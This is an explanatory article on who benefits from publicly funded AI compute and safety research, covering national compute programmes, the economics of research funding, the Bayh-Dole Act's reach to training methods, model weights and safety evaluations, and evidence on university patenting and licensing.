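# Who should capture the value of publicly funded AI compute and safety research

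## What is public AI compute, and what does it mean to capture its value?

Public AI compute is computing power that governments pay for and give, or sell cheaply, to selected users who build or study artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those users are academic researchers, though many programmes also admit companies. Governments have bought scientific computers for decades to forecast the weather, model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons. Large AI models created a new demand for public computing in the early 2020s, because the machines that train them cost more than most universities and small firms can afford. Governments responded with national compute programmes, and several also fund research on making AI safe.

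Both kinds of spending raise the question of who should benefit. A company may train a model on a public machine and sell it. A university team may publish a method that a much richer firm then uses. In both cases, the chip maker earns money from the hardware. The United States has debated a similar question since 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act let recipients of federal research money own what they invent with it.

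### Compute, weights and safety research

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, describes compute as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure such as cabling and cooling. In AI, the central piece of hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Programmes often measure machine time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a project that runs 100 chips for ten days uses 24,000 GPU-hours. A grant of machine time is called an allocation.

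A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs its task. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further, so the weights are often the most valuable product of a training run on a public machine. The developer can keep them private and sell answers through an online service, share them with approved users, or publish them for anyone to download.

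AI safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and to test them for dangerous behaviour. Research on making systems more capable has a different purpose, but both need GPUs and the two overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more dependably also makes it a better product. Davies and Vipra give safety as an example of research that might be neglected without public compute, because it does not align with commercial priorities.

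### Four ways for a state to provide compute

Davies and Vipra sort existing programmes into four families. In the oldest, direct provision of general-purpose machines, the state buys a large computer that many sciences share. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers, which have supported work ranging from weather forecasting to COVID-19 research, are an example. Such machines remain useful if AI turns out to matter less to science than its promoters expect, though this breadth can spread money thinly across different types of computing.

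Direct provision can also focus on AI, as the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource does. Its machines rely on GPUs, and users typically want flexible access to a few chips more than a long booking on a huge system. But some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that a government buying hardware explicitly for AI has fewer possible sellers and so less bargaining power.

Decentralised provision uses public resources to support a network of smaller facilities, which may be publicly or privately owned. China's municipally owned data centres are the main example. It is still unclear whether the approach works at national scale with very large sums.

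In market-based provision, the state pays part of the user's bill with a commercial supplier, without having to build anything itself. Under the Indian government's IndiaAI mission, approved researchers, non-profits and public bodies choose the chips or cloud service they want and then apply for a subsidy. Officials don't have to guess which hardware will last, but they have less control over the infrastructure and what people do with it. Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that some such schemes needlessly subsidise deals between large domestic companies and large foreign suppliers of AI hardware.

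Most public compute programmes are hybrids. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which Davies and Vipra class as AI-focused direct provision, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Some of those contributions were cloud credits from firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, as Nagar and Eaves (2025) note in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*. Firms that donate credits also benefit if researchers learn to do their work on the firms' platforms.

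### What there is to capture, and who may get it

The benefits of public compute include money, knowledge and public safety. The financial benefits include sales, profits, licence fees and the computing bills that users avoid. Knowledge includes published findings, code, data and the skills people acquire. Public safety means fewer accidents and less misuse, which benefits even people who have never heard of the programme. A test that exposes a dangerous flaw in a widely used model may protect millions of people who can't be charged for it.

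Control, the fourth kind, is the power to decide who uses a machine, who holds a model's weights and on what terms others may run it. Ownership or access does not always bring control. A government that owns Nvidia chips still depends on CUDA, the Nvidia software that the chips require. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, separates control from openness for this reason. It notes that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face gives the public wide access to AI tools, but a company controls the platform.

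Several parties stand to gain, and one organisation can be more than one of them:

| Party | What it may gain |
|---|---|
| Users of the machines | Computing they would otherwise have to buy; ownership of the models they train, where the terms allow it |
| Chip and cloud vendors | Sales revenue, whatever the research yields; users who know their software |
| Universities | Publications, staff who might otherwise leave for industry, sometimes patent income |
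| AI laboratories | Published methods and trained recruits; in some programmes, machine time |
| The treasury | Fees, royalties or shares where the terms provide for them; taxes in any case |
| The public | New products, open knowledge, protection from unsafe systems |

Economists of innovation use "value capture" as a neutral term for the share of an invention's benefits that a party receives. In the debate on public compute, people usually use it to describe a danger. Davies and Vipra define it as "the risk of public investment primarily benefitting private interests", and they describe two routes. The first is direct use of the facilities, where a large technology company trains or runs models on public machines and keeps all the resulting value. The second is commercialisation of research outputs, as when a firm builds a product on work that academics did with public machine time. Davies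 and Vipra treat the purchase of hardware as a separate but related problem. Few companies make AI chips, so buying the hardware can itself move public money to firms that already dominate the market.

The study draws on desk research, interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, and two roundtables with academics and civil society groups. Its list of interviewees includes officials from the US National Science Foundation and from EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, but nobody from a chip maker, a cloud company or an AI laboratory. Interviewees said that officials in most of the jurisdictions were actively exploring conditions on use. Open publication and particular licences were the most common requirements. Profit-sharing, equity (a public ownership stake in the company that benefits) and limits on later commercialisation were rarely used. Davies and Vipra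 attribute this to the programmes' focus on basic research, which seldom yields a product to share in.

The interviews with officials and academics are good evidence of the terms that programme designers had adopted by early 2025, but weaker evidence of the size of the problem, because they cannot measure how much private firms have gained.

### Why markets underfund knowledge

Compute and the knowledge it produces are different kinds of goods. A GPU is rival because while one project is using it, no other project can use the same hour. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls compute the most clearly rival layer of the AI supply chain and describes released weights as non-rival, because one person can copy them without leaving less for anyone else. A good is public if it is non-rival and its maker cannot exclude anyone from using it. Nagar and Eaves observe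 that organisations that mainly create public goods, especially universities, earn little from them and therefore cannot pay for large numbers of chips.

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the classic statement of the problem. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* starts from the low cost of passing information on. If copying costs nothing, the efficient price is zero, since any charge turns away someone who could have benefited at no cost to others. But at a price of zero, nobody has a reason to pay for the research. Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it and have no need to pay afterward.

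Patents help only in part, because no patent system can make everyone who benefits from a discovery pay for it. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. To reward the discoverer fully, a patent would have to let them charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, every inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find.

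Suppose a method costs $1 million to develop and would save 100 firms $50,000 each. Society would gain $5 million from spending $1 million. But if the developer can collect from only ten firms before the others copy the method, it earns at most $500,000, so a profit-seeking company would not develop it. Arrow expected this underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to further research, and he concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance part of it.

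Terence Kealey disputes this, arguing in a 1996 book, reviewed in *Issues in Science and Technology* as *A Science Funding Contrarian*, that science would do better without government support. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of federal support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidy but finds that the empirical evidence reaffirms the general presumption of underinvestment. Nelson himself came to think the market-failure account was incomplete. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, he complains that it treats universities as a fix for market failure and ignores how scientific communities work. He also corrects his 1959 assumption that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, as courts have since allowed many such patents. He still thinks these patents are a bad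 idea, because their owners can keep rival researchers out.

### Why the inventor may not be the one who profits

Underfunding is a reason for the state to pay, but it doesn't determine who profits afterwards. The standard account of what does is *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece's revision of his 1986 paper. To earn anything from an idea, a firm also needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, marketing and after-sales service. Where rivals can easily copy the idea, profit tends to go to whoever controls the assets that are hard to obtain. In the rare case where established firms have a complete monopoly over those assets, they could take all the profit.

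Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide, and competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. The American firms General Electric and Technicare already had the technical skill, sales forces and reputation. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. The collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

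According to the theory, inventors can avoid this if they have a strong patent or a secret that competitors cannot work out. They then have time to build the missing assets, or can license the idea on good terms. Teece gives the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for planning problems, as an example of something almost impossible to protect. Much AI research is similarly hard to protect.

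*FlashAttention* (Dao et al., 2022) introduced a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. The method processes the data in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, which gives exactly the same result with far fewer slow transfers. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that attention runs two to three times faster this way than with standard code. Attention is only part of a model's work, so suppose the method cuts a total computing bill by 10 per cent. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on compute would save $100 million, and a university group that spends $100,000 would save $10,000. Both received the same free information, but the laboratory would gain ten thousand times as much because it owns or rents ten thousand times as much compute, the rival good. These savings would be the same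 whether a company or taxpayers funded the research.

Who keeps the savings from a shared method depends partly on how competitive the market is. Competition among many firms using the method should lower prices for customers, but if a few firms control the necessary chips, they can keep more of the savings. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect the second outcome for the most capable general-purpose models. They think patents and secrecy will not keep rivals out for long, but tight control of complementary assets will. Their list of six such assets begins with compute and includes non-public training data and safety and governance procedures. If they are right about safety procedures, published safety research could strengthen a large laboratory's commercial position while also protecting the public.

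This forecast is based on the history of other industries. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge a contrary view, stated bluntly in a leaked 2023 Google memo, that open-source developers would overtake the large companies as adapting models became cheaper. They also suggest that shared access to complementary assets might preserve competition. Public compute is one way to share such an asset, so a public programme can weaken the incumbents' advantage through the users it admits, but it can also reinforce that advantage through the chips it buys and the papers it produces.

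### Two views of what the public is owed

People who agree on the economics still disagree about what the state should ask for. One view is that taxpayers who carry the risk of an investment deserve a direct return when it succeeds, as any private investor would. Most research projects produce nothing anyone can sell, so on this view the state makes a poor bargain if it pays for the failures and takes no share of the successes. Sieker and colleagues express the grievance behind this view when they write that a few capture the benefits of AI "while the risks are borne by the public". The return need not be cash. They propose public control and open models, while others would ask for fees, royalties or shares.

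The opposing view is that wide use is itself the return. Arrow's reasoning supports this view, because a royalty on knowledge discourages some people from using it, and society as a whole bears the loss. Firms that prosper from publicly funded results hire people and pay taxes, so the treasury recovers part of its spending without having to pick winners or negotiate contracts. A direct charge might also deter the small companies and researchers whom public compute is supposed to help. In *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, an earlier briefing from the same project, Davies and Vipra (2024) present the choice as a balance between open access for research and returns to the public purse.

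The case for a direct return assumes that the state can identify the successes and collect from them at reasonable cost, which is hard when many people build on a result before it earns any money. The case for relying on taxes assumes that the profits arise where the treasury can tax them, but foreign companies can use published research as easily as domestic ones. Arrow's argument for a price of zero applies to information, not to machines. Time on public GPUs is limited and costs money to provide, so giving free hours to companies that could pay leaves fewer for researchers who cannot afford them.

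## What rights does the Bayh-Dole Act create, and do they reach AI models?

For patentable inventions, the United States largely adopted the second view in the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets funding recipients keep what they invent and gives the government no royalty. Congress dropped a repayment clause from the original bill. The public is supposed to benefit when someone develops and sells the invention, and the government keeps a few powers in case that fails. But the Act covers only inventions, and some of the most valuable products of an AI project, including model weights, may not count as inventions.

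### From grant to patent

Suppose a professor at an American university has a federal grant to study how language models learn, and devises a way to train them with half the computing. The Act applies if the grant is a funding agreement and the method is a subject invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a funding agreement is a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research that the federal government wholly or partly funds. A subject invention is one that the recipient "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" during that research, meaning that the recipient formed a complete idea of it or first made it work.

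Either step is enough. The method is a subject invention if the professor had the idea before the grant began but first made it work in the funded project, or if the idea came during the project and the first successful test came later, on a company's machines.

The professor, as the inventor, is the first owner. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), which OpenJurist's *35 U.S.C. § 201* lists as the leading case on the Act's definitions, the Supreme Court held that federal funding does not automatically give a university legal ownership of an invention. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign inventions to the university, but then signed a company's document that immediately assigned them to that company. Roche, which had bought the relevant part of the company's business, kept its rights. The government's standard patent clause, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations as *Rights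 to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, requires universities to obtain written assignments from their technical staff. A similar dispute could still arise if an AI professor works part-time for a company.

The clause also requires the university to report the invention to the funding agency within two months after the professor describes it in writing to the university's patent staff. The university then has two years to decide whether to keep title, and another year to apply for a patent. Publication shortens these periods because US law gives an inventor only one year after publishing to apply. AI researchers often publish quickly, so a university may have to decide within about ten months of the paper. In Europe, publication normally rules out a patent at once. If the university misses a deadline or does not want the invention, the agency may take title.

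A university that keeps title can license the method to one company exclusively or to many. It must make reasonable efforts to find small firms as licensees, and it generally needs the agency's approval to transfer its US rights.

The Bayh-Dole Act covers individuals, small firms and nonprofits. An executive order extended the same treatment to businesses of any size, although separate laws for NASA and the Department of Energy can give the government title instead. A large AI company with a federal research contract can therefore usually own what it invents.

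### Who receives the licence income

Suppose the training method earns the university $1 million in royalties, and patenting and licensing cost it $100,000. The university must share royalties with the inventor, but the Act doesn't set a percentage. If the university's policy is to pay inventors a third of what remains after costs, the professor receives $300,000. The university keeps $600,000, which it must spend on scientific research or education.

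The Treasury would receive no royalty even if the method earned $1 billion. It does collect income tax on the professor's share and on any profit the licensee makes. The duty to spend the balance on research or education applies only to nonprofits, so a company that earned the same $1 million from a subject invention could pay it out to shareholders.

The Treasury can receive a share of the licence income from government laboratories that nonprofit contractors run. The contractor first deducts its costs and payments to inventors. If the balance exceeds 5 per cent of the laboratory's annual budget, the contractor pays the Treasury 15 per cent of the excess. It spends the rest on research and education at the laboratory. For example, a laboratory with a $1 billion budget and $60 million in net licence income would exceed the threshold by $10 million, so the Treasury would receive $1.5 million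 and the laboratory would keep $58.5 million. Before 2011 the rate was 75 per cent, and the Treasury would have received $7.5 million.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), federal agencies that collect royalties themselves still face the higher rate. If an agency's royalties, after payments to inventors, exceed 5 per cent of its budget, it must pay 75 per cent of the excess to the Treasury. Congress therefore has rules for taking a share of very large licence incomes, but did not apply them to universities working under ordinary grants.

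### What the government keeps

The government receives a free, irrevocable, non-exclusive licence to use each subject invention anywhere in the world, or to have someone else use it on the government's behalf. For example, the Defense Department could train its own models with the professor's method, or pay a contractor to do so, without owing the university anything. But the licence covers only the invention, not the university's code, training data or model weights, so the department might have to spend heavily on computing to get the same result.

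An agency also has march-in rights, which let it require further licences when one of four conditions is met, though no agency has ever used them.

As another safeguard, the U.S. Code's *Preference for United States industry* requires a company that wants the exclusive right to use or sell a subject invention in the United States to agree to make the resulting products substantially there. The agency can waive this requirement if the owner has tried and failed to find such a licensee, or if domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible. The requirement does not apply to non-exclusive licences.

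It is unclear how this rule applies to AI. It covers products "produced through the use of" the invention, so a model trained with the professor's method could count as a product, and training as its manufacture. An exclusive licensee would then have to do most of its training in American data centres. Alternatively, "manufactured" could refer only to physical goods, in which case a company that sells answers through an online service manufactures nothing. The first reading would keep more of the work in the United States, but it extends "manufactured" beyond the factories Congress had in mind when it chose the word in 1980.

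The agency can also refuse to let the recipient keep title in "exceptional circumstances", if it decides that this would better serve the Act's aims. It must do so in the funding agreement, before anyone knows what the research will produce. It must set out the facts in writing, explain specifically how the restriction would serve those aims, and send copies to the recipient and to the Commerce Department, which can object. The recipient can appeal to the head of the agency and then to the Court of Federal Claims. Even if the restriction stands, the recipient can later ask for greater rights in a particular invention.

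An agency that funds research on tests for dangerous AI behaviour might use this power to stop a university from giving one company exclusive rights to a test. It could cite the U.S. Code's stated aim of promoting competition without "unduly encumbering future research and discovery". The university could reply that commercialization is also one of the Act's aims, and that no company would turn the test into a dependable product without exclusive rights. The regulations allow the agency to limit its restriction to a particular field or market, which would be easier to defend than a general ban on ownership.

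Agencies can ask for yearly reports on each invention, including the date of first sale and gross royalties. But the law makes these reports confidential, so the public cannot use them to find out who profited.

All these powers depend on knowing that an invention came from federally funded research, which can be hard to establish. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some patents omit the required statement of federal support or identify the wrong funding agreement. In doubtful cases, officials may have to compare the patent with publications and the inventors' grants. GAO lists computer technology among the fields where federally funded research leads to many patents, so the problem is relevant to AI.

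### Which AI outputs are subject inventions?

An invention, for the Act's purposes, is something that "is or may be patentable". New plant varieties are the only addition. Applying this test to the outputs of a grant-funded AI project gives different answers:

| Output | Subject invention? | Other rules that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, if patentable | Trade secrecy until publication |
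| Source code | Not the text; possibly the method it carries out | Copyright, with a federal licence |
| Dataset | No | Federal data rights; copyright in an original selection or arrangement |
| Model weights | Probably not | Copyright, data rights and trade secrecy, all with open questions |
| Safety evaluation | Usually not, though a new testing technique might be | Copyright in the questions and code; data rights in the results |
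| Finding kept secret | Yes, if patentable | Trade secrecy; possibly data rights |

Training methods are the most likely to qualify, but courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas, and a training method consists largely of mathematics. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases rejected patents that merely applied generic machine learning to television schedules and live events. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office accepted a way of training a model on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones. The panel treated this as an improvement to how the model itself worked. The professor's cheaper training method looks more like the one in *Desjardins*.

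Copyright protects a program's source code, and a patent may also protect the method the program carries out. Even if the professor publishes the code under an open licence, the method remains a subject invention that the university must report.

The eCFR's *Intangible property* (section 200.315 of Title 2) sets the general rule for copyright and data under federal awards. The recipient may hold the copyright in works it produces, but the agency may reproduce, publish or otherwise use them for federal purposes and authorise others to do the same. The agency can also require the recipient to put them in a public repository. Because an agency can use these rights to get the professor's code to the public, copyright is more useful for openness than the patent licence. A Defense Department rule reprinted in Authors Alliance's *Legal Pathways to Open Access* (2024) reserves a similar licence.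 Some awards have special terms, such as the Department of Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions (GDNP-419)* (2019), which combine the standard patent clause with a separate data clause for programmes under particular statutes.

Section 200.315 covers datasets produced under an award, even if they don't qualify for copyright. Copyright protects an original way of selecting or arranging facts, but not the facts themselves. The government may "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use" the data either way, and may authorise others to use it for federal purposes.

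A safety evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves dangerously, usually includes questions, a scoring program and scores. Copyright can protect the questions and the program, and the scores are data. The researchers may want to keep the questions private, because a developer could train a model on published questions and make the test useless. Members of the public can request the underlying data under the Freedom of Information Act only if an agency used the published findings to develop a binding rule. Even then, the funding recipient need not hand over trade secrets, or material that must stay confidential until the researchers publish it.

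### The unsettled status of model weights

US patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and materials. On the most natural reading, a model's weights are information, not an invention. A lawyer could argue that a computer loaded with particular weights is a new machine, and could therefore be a subject invention if it does something no earlier machine did. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act would cover at most the machine's new way of working, and anyone who wanted the model would still need a copy of the weights. OpenJurist counts only 11 decisions that apply the Act's definitions, the latest in February 2024, so courts have had few chances to clarify them.

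Copyright is also doubtful. It requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture. A model might count as the work of the people who wrote its training code and chose its data and settings, but an automated process sets the weights to values that no person chose or could have predicted. If copyright applies, the agency has its usual licence to use the weights for federal purposes.

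If it does not, the agency could argue that weights are "data produced under a Federal award" because, read literally, they are recorded numbers that came out of the funded project. If that argument succeeded, the agency could obtain and publish them. The developer would answer with the definition of "research data" in the same section, which covers the factual material that scientists need to validate findings and excludes trade secrets and commercial information. The wording favors the agency, because that definition belongs to the rule on information requests, while the government's general right refers simply to "data". But a company would have good reason to fight this reading, since it could lose control of a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

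A university might need federal approval to license a model exclusively to one company. A recipient cannot "encumber" intangible property from an award without approval, and model weights may well be intangible property. In comments on an earlier draft of the rule, AUTM, the association of technology transfer professionals, warned that a proposed definition of "encumbrance" seemed to require federal approval before owners could license their patents and copyrights. That broad reading would cover an exclusive licence to a model. On a narrower reading, encumbering property means something like pledging it as security for a loan, and ordinary licensing is unaffected.

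The section belongs to a larger set of grant rules, which the Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed to amend on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on 7 December, when McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) reported on universities' objections.

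### Secrets and inventions made by AI

A developer who keeps weights private can usually protect them as a trade secret if they are valuable because others do not know them and the developer takes reasonable steps to guard them. Practical knowledge, such as which mixture of training data works best, can usually be protected in the same way.

It is harder to justify keeping a patentable method secret if it came from a federal grant. The university must report the method to the funding agency, which may take title if the university does not. The agency can keep the report confidential while someone applies for a patent, but the patent itself will publish the method. The university has no such duty to report an unpatentable finding. Bayh-Dole therefore gives the government more influence over a patentable improvement in training than over an unpatentable discovery that may be worth just as much.

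This gap may grow as AI systems do more of the research. The federal appeals court for patent cases held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that US patent law recognises only human inventors. In November 2025 the Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a person formed a definite idea of the complete invention. The 2024 test was whether each named person contributed significantly, and the office now uses it only to decide which of several people are joint inventors.

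If the professor works out the training method and has a model write the code, the professor is the inventor. The case is harder if the professor asks a group of AI agents for a cheaper way to train models and they return a finished method. The professor might qualify as an inventor by adding something essential, such as by seeing that the method works only under certain conditions and redesigning it. But someone who merely recognises that a finished method is good has probably not conceived it.

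If no human conceived the method, nobody can patent it, so it is hard to call it a subject invention, even if federal money paid for the whole project. The university would have no title under the Act, and the government would have no patent licence or march-in rights. If the university published the method, everyone could use it for free. If a company with a federal contract kept it secret, the agency would have to rely on its data rights or on special terms in the contract.

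### Free machine time without a grant

Public compute programmes often give researchers machine time but no money. Under the regulations in the eCFR, letting someone use a government-owned research facility, with the normal technical help, does not create a funding agreement, whether or not the user pays. If a start-up trains a model on a free allocation at a national laboratory and has no other federal support, Bayh-Dole gives the government no patent licence or march-in right and imposes no manufacturing rule on the start-up. The laboratory's user agreement may still impose its own terms.

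Fellowships and training grants give the funding agency no rights in the recipient's inventions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property* repeats this rule for health department awards. A doctoral student with a federal fellowship and free computing time on a federal supercomputer could therefore invent a training method entirely at public expense, and the government would get no rights to it under the Act.

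The exemption refers only to government-owned facilities, but many public machines belong to universities that bought them with federal grants. In one example in the regulations, someone buys an instrument with government funds and later uses it for a separate project. An invention from the separate project is not a subject invention if private money pays all of that project's expenses and the project does not interfere with the government's project or add to its costs. A company that pays all the expenses of its own project on a university cluster fits this example well.

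The case is less clear for a researcher with a free allocation on the same cluster if a federal grant is still paying for the electricity and staff. The allocation could be an agreement for research that the government partly funds, a reading supported by the definition of a funding agreement, which includes subcontracts "of any type" for such research. Or the grant could be paying the university to run a facility that the researcher merely uses, as at a national laboratory. The second reading treats similar users alike and seems more sensible, but the wording does not settle which is correct.

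Whether the Act applies to research done with cloud credits depends on who pays for the credits. If an agency includes them in a research grant, the grant is a funding agreement like any other research grant. If a cloud company donates them, as several did for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the company, not the government, has paid for the computing. A federal agency may still have chosen the recipient and run the programme, but that alone does not look like federal funding of the research.

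Many academic users also have ordinary research grants, and the Act still applies to them when their computing is free or privately funded. If the professor conceives the training method in the course of the grant project, it is a subject invention even if a company supplied every GPU-hour. Keeping separate accounts for the two sources of money does not change this.

A company can avoid the Act by sponsoring a separate project. In the regulations' example, a government-funded project aims to expand scientific understanding, and a closely related industry project turns the new knowledge into usable technology. Inventions from the industry project are not subject inventions as long as that project lies outside the work promised to the government and does not detract from it. An AI company can therefore read the professor's published findings, pay for its own follow-up research and own the resulting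 inventions outright.

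## Did Bayh-Dole get research used, and who was paid?

Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act mainly to get federally funded inventions into use. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *Universities*, cite the Act's opening text to show that enriching universities was not the primary goal. The Act has therefore worked if companies and the public use more of this research than they would have without it. Patents and licence income are easier to count than use, but both can grow while use stays the same.

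### The 28,000 government patents

Supporters of the bill told Congress that federal agencies owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of them, and that useful inventions were therefore going to waste. People still cite the figure, as Palmer (2026) did in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* to explain why the Act was necessary.

The legal scholar Eisenberg (1996) re-examined the government's own patent count in *Public Research and Private Development*. At the end of the 1976 fiscal year, agencies held 28,021 unexpired patents, 63 per cent of them from the Defense Department. That department generally let contractors keep the inventions they wanted, so most of its patents covered inventions that a company had already turned down. Unsurprisingly, it had licensed only 282 of its 17,632 patents. The Department of Health, Education and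 Welfare, which was more reluctant to give up ownership, had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23 per cent.

Licence statistics are also a poor measure of use because they leave out use that didn't require a formal licence. A government-commissioned study acknowledged in 1968 that companies could use government-owned inventions without one, and unpatented discoveries required no licence at all.

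The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the Act, disputes the claim that the unused inventions had little commercial potential. According to a 1968 report to Congress in its *Digital Library*, grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had produced hundreds of promising compounds that nobody was testing, because drug makers would not pay for tests without a chance of exclusive rights. This is better evidence than the 28,000 figure because it includes a reason for the neglect. It applies best to products that are expensive to test and cheap to copy, such as drugs, whereas a company can often try a new AI training method on its own machines in days or weeks.

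The government began changing its policy well before 1980. From 1968, NIH signed agreements that let approved universities keep and license their inventions, and the National Science Foundation later did the same. The coalition credits these agreements with a wave of new products. If it is right, part of what people attribute to the Act started before the Act passed. But the Carter administration halted the NIH agreements in the late 1970s, and only a law could make the policy secure.

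An agency can grant an exclusive licence too, so the need for exclusive licences does not explain why universities should own the patents. Universities told Congress they would handle licensing better because they knew the inventions and could involve the inventors. But several also said they preferred non-exclusive licences. Eisenberg notes that a patent any company can license gives no company a stronger reason to develop the invention than free publication would.

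### Patenting before and after the Act

The best-known before-and-after study is Mowery, Nelson and colleagues (2001), in *The growth of patenting and licensing by U.S. universities*. It covers the University of California and Stanford, which had licensed inventions for years before the Act, and Columbia, which began in earnest only afterwards. Mowery and Ziedonis (2001), in *Numbers, Quality, and Entry*, summarise this research and add an analysis of patents from all US universities. They compare inventions that researchers reported to California and Stanford in the five years before the Act with those from 1984 to 1988:

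| | California, 1975–79 | California, 1984–88 | Stanford, 1975–79 | Stanford, 1984–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions reported per year | 140 | 237 | 74 | 149 |
| Share of patents licensed | 25% | 35% | 63% | 64% |
| Share of licences earning any income | 84% | 47% | 90% | 76% |

(The last row leaves out Stanford's software licences.)

Researchers at both universities reported far more inventions after the Act, but California's largest one-year percentage increase came in 1978–79, before Congress passed it. Biomedical research was already expanding because of earlier federal spending and the new techniques of genetic engineering. The biomedical share of income from California's five best-earning inventions rose from 19 per cent in 1975 to 54 per cent in 1980. Patent law was changing too. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a broad biotechnology patent, and a specialised appeals court that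 opened in 1982 tended to favour patent owners. Mowery and Ziedonis conclude that much of the growth in biomedical patenting at the two universities would have happened without the Act.

The fall in the share of licences that earned money suggests that the universities were marketing less promising inventions. At California, about 15 per cent of reported inventions became patents in the first period and 14 per cent in the second. Combined with the figures in the table, these rates imply that the university licensed roughly five patents from each year's inventions before the Act and 11 afterwards. If each patent had one licence, the number of licences that earned money rose only from about four to five. The extra effort may still have been worthwhile, since one very successful licence can pay for many failures.

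Mowery and Ziedonis also tested whether universities had begun to patent less important inventions. They counted how often later patents cited each university patent within six years, and compared the result with similar patents from outside universities. Patents from the University of California and Stanford showed no decline. But patents from universities that started patenting after the Act were cited less often, and by patents in a narrower range of fields, than those from experienced universities. There were many such newcomers, as the number of universities with a licensing office rose from 25 in 1980 to 200 in 1990.

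These comparisons cannot isolate the Act's effect because it applied to every American university at once, so no similar universities remained under the old rules for comparison.

### A Norwegian reform and a test of NIH funding

Norway is a better comparison, although its reform was different. Until the end of 2002, Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright, an arrangement known as the professor's privilege. A reform then gave universities the majority of the rights, as is typical in the United States. In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, Hvide and Jones (2018) used data on Norwegian workers, firms and patents to compare university researchers with people working elsewhere.

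The rates at which university researchers started companies and patented inventions both fell by about half. Measures of the quality of their start-ups and patents also fell. In *University innovation and the 'professor's privilege'*, a shorter account of the work, Hvide and Jones report that the rate of new companies in Norway as a whole did not change, so a general economic slump cannot explain the fall.

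The likely reason is that the professors had less to gain from the extra work of turning a discovery into a business. University offices are supposed to make up for this by handling patents and finding licensees, but in Norway their help evidently was not enough in the first five years. New offices might do better as they gain experience.

We can learn little from the reform about whether Bayh-Dole improved on government ownership, because Norway took rights from professors, not from the state. But the reform weakens the argument that universities are the best owners. It also suggests that the inventor's share of royalties, which Bayh-Dole leaves each university to set, makes a difference.

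Other research shows that companies can benefit from public science without licensing it. The economist Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues (2019) measured how NIH spending affects patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. They traced grants to the resulting papers, and then to the company patents that cited those papers. NIH may spend more where companies already see opportunities, so the economists used quirks in the funding rules to separate the effect of the spending from the effect of those opportunities. NIH divides its budget among institutes for different diseases, so an application may succeed at one institute when an equally good one fails at another that has run out of money.

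An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents. This is good evidence that public research leads to private invention, at least in medicine. But it doesn't measure the effect of the Bayh-Dole Act, because a company that develops its own drug from a published paper doesn't need a university licence.

### Who earned the licence income

American universities earned $3.6 billion from patents and licences in 2023, according to Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn*. Income fell by nearly a quarter in 2024, to about $2.7 billion. A small number of inventions earn most of the money, so one large settlement or the expiry of one valuable patent can change the total sharply.

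In 1995, each university's five top-earning inventions brought in 66 per cent of licence income at the University of California, 85 per cent at Stanford and 94 per cent at Columbia. All five of California's were biomedical. More recently, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that only four of the institute's 605 active licences had earned more than $1 million each.

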